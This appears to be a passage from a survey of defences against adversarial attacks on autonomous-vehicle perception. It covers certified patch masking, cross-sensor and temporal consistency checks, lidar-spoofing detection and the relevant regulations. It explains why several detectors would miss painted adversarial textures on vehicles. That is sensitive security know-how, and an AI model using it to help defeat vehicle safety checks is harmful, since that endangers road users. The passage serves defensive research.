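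Newer work has reduced the computation needed for simpler tasks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) certifies image classifiers with one round of masking instead of the two that the previous best method needed. It places overlapping masks so that k of them fully cover the patch wherever it is. Those k masked pictures should all produce the true label, even if the patch controls the labels of the others. For patches of up to 3% of the picture, the method certified up to 13.4 percentage points more pictures than the previous best one.

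The number of masks rises steeply with the size of the patch. To cover a square patch once, the method needs about

⌈L / (M − p)⌉²

masks, where L is the side of the picture, M is the side of a mask, p is the side of the patch, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a picture 224 pixels wide and masks of 100 pixels, a 39-pixel patch takes 16 masks and a 90-pixel patch takes 529. Larger masks would reduce the number, but a mask large enough to cover a fully textured car would hide the car.

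*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to multi-label classification, which lists the objects in an image, and reaches a certified AP of 0.45 on COCO. It does not locate the objects, so a vehicle's planner could not use its output to steer around them.

### Checks across time and sensors

Consistency checks look for results that conflict with each other or with how real objects move. *ADoPT* (2023), a defence against false lidar points, describes two earlier checks for camera images. AdvIT estimates how each pixel moves between frames and looks for changes that do not fit that movement. PercepGuard compares an object's label with the movement of its box, so a "person" moving at 50 km/h would raise an alarm.

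PercepGuard could catch a moving car that a texture makes the detector label as a person. But it has nothing to check if the detector draws no box, which is the aim of most adversarial vehicle textures. AdvIT may miss a painted texture because the paint moves with the car, so its pixels follow a natural path from frame to frame.

*AD²* proposes a network that compares images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments and learns to recognise the irregularities that attacks on the images cause. A printed texture does not necessarily cause these irregularities, because it is a real surface that all three cameras record from their own positions.

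The clearest published numbers are for a defence against lidar spoofing. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check that predicts from past motion where each object should be and compares this with the detector's output. The check found fake cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, and ran 41 times a second, fast enough for normal driving. The study left attacks that insert a fake car into many successive frames to later work, so its results may not apply to adversarial textures, which are present in every frame.

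Comparing camera detections with lidar is more promising, because paint barely affects the laser's distance measurements. If the lidar detects a solid object in the lane and the camera detector finds nothing, the car can slow down. This works only if each sensor has its own detector. Networks such as DeepInteraction merge the data before detecting objects, so they have no separate lidar result to compare. The designers must also decide how often the car may brake for steam, spray or a false reflection.

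A system could also view the object from another position. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) trains a network to choose the next viewpoint and combine the views, using all 41 vehicle models in the CARLA simulator. Moving could help because a texture works badly from some angles, but a car in traffic has little freedom to choose its viewpoint, and EOT makes the texture work from many of them.

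### What the rules ask of manufacturers

UN Regulation No. 155 is the main binding text on vehicle cybersecurity, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. To have a vehicle type approved, the manufacturer must run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess and reduce the risks to that type, and test whether its security measures work. The manufacturer chooses the tests, and the regulation does not mention adversarial textures.

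Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, such as forged messages and corrupted software updates. The entry closest to an adversarial texture is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and the annex gives the example of a magnet used on a gearbox sensor. It is debatable whether the regulation covers a painted van, because its definition of cybersecurity concerns threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, and the paint on another vehicle has no physical contact with them.

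ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" of an AI component. A detector that misses an oddly painted van has such an insufficiency, whether or not the paint was meant to deceive it. This gives manufacturers a reason to test detectors on unusual paintwork, although the specification's scope does not name adversarial textures.

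Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". But Article 2 exempts AI in products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Act instead amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is also voluntary. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which averages results over many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification as the defences that have best withstood attack. It notes that they reduce accuracy or add computing time. Its examples of physical attacks include stickers on road signs, but it sets no test that a vehicle must pass.

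Official bodies treat the danger as credible but do not say how likely it is. In a 2021 report on AI in autonomous driving, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre warned of attacks using paint on the road and stickers on stop signs. The US road-safety agency NHTSA, in its voluntary cybersecurity guidance of 2022, asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs and inputs that cause machine-learning systems to make false detections. Under Regulation No. 155, each manufacturer rates the risk for its own vehicles and shows the assessment to the approval authority, not to the public.
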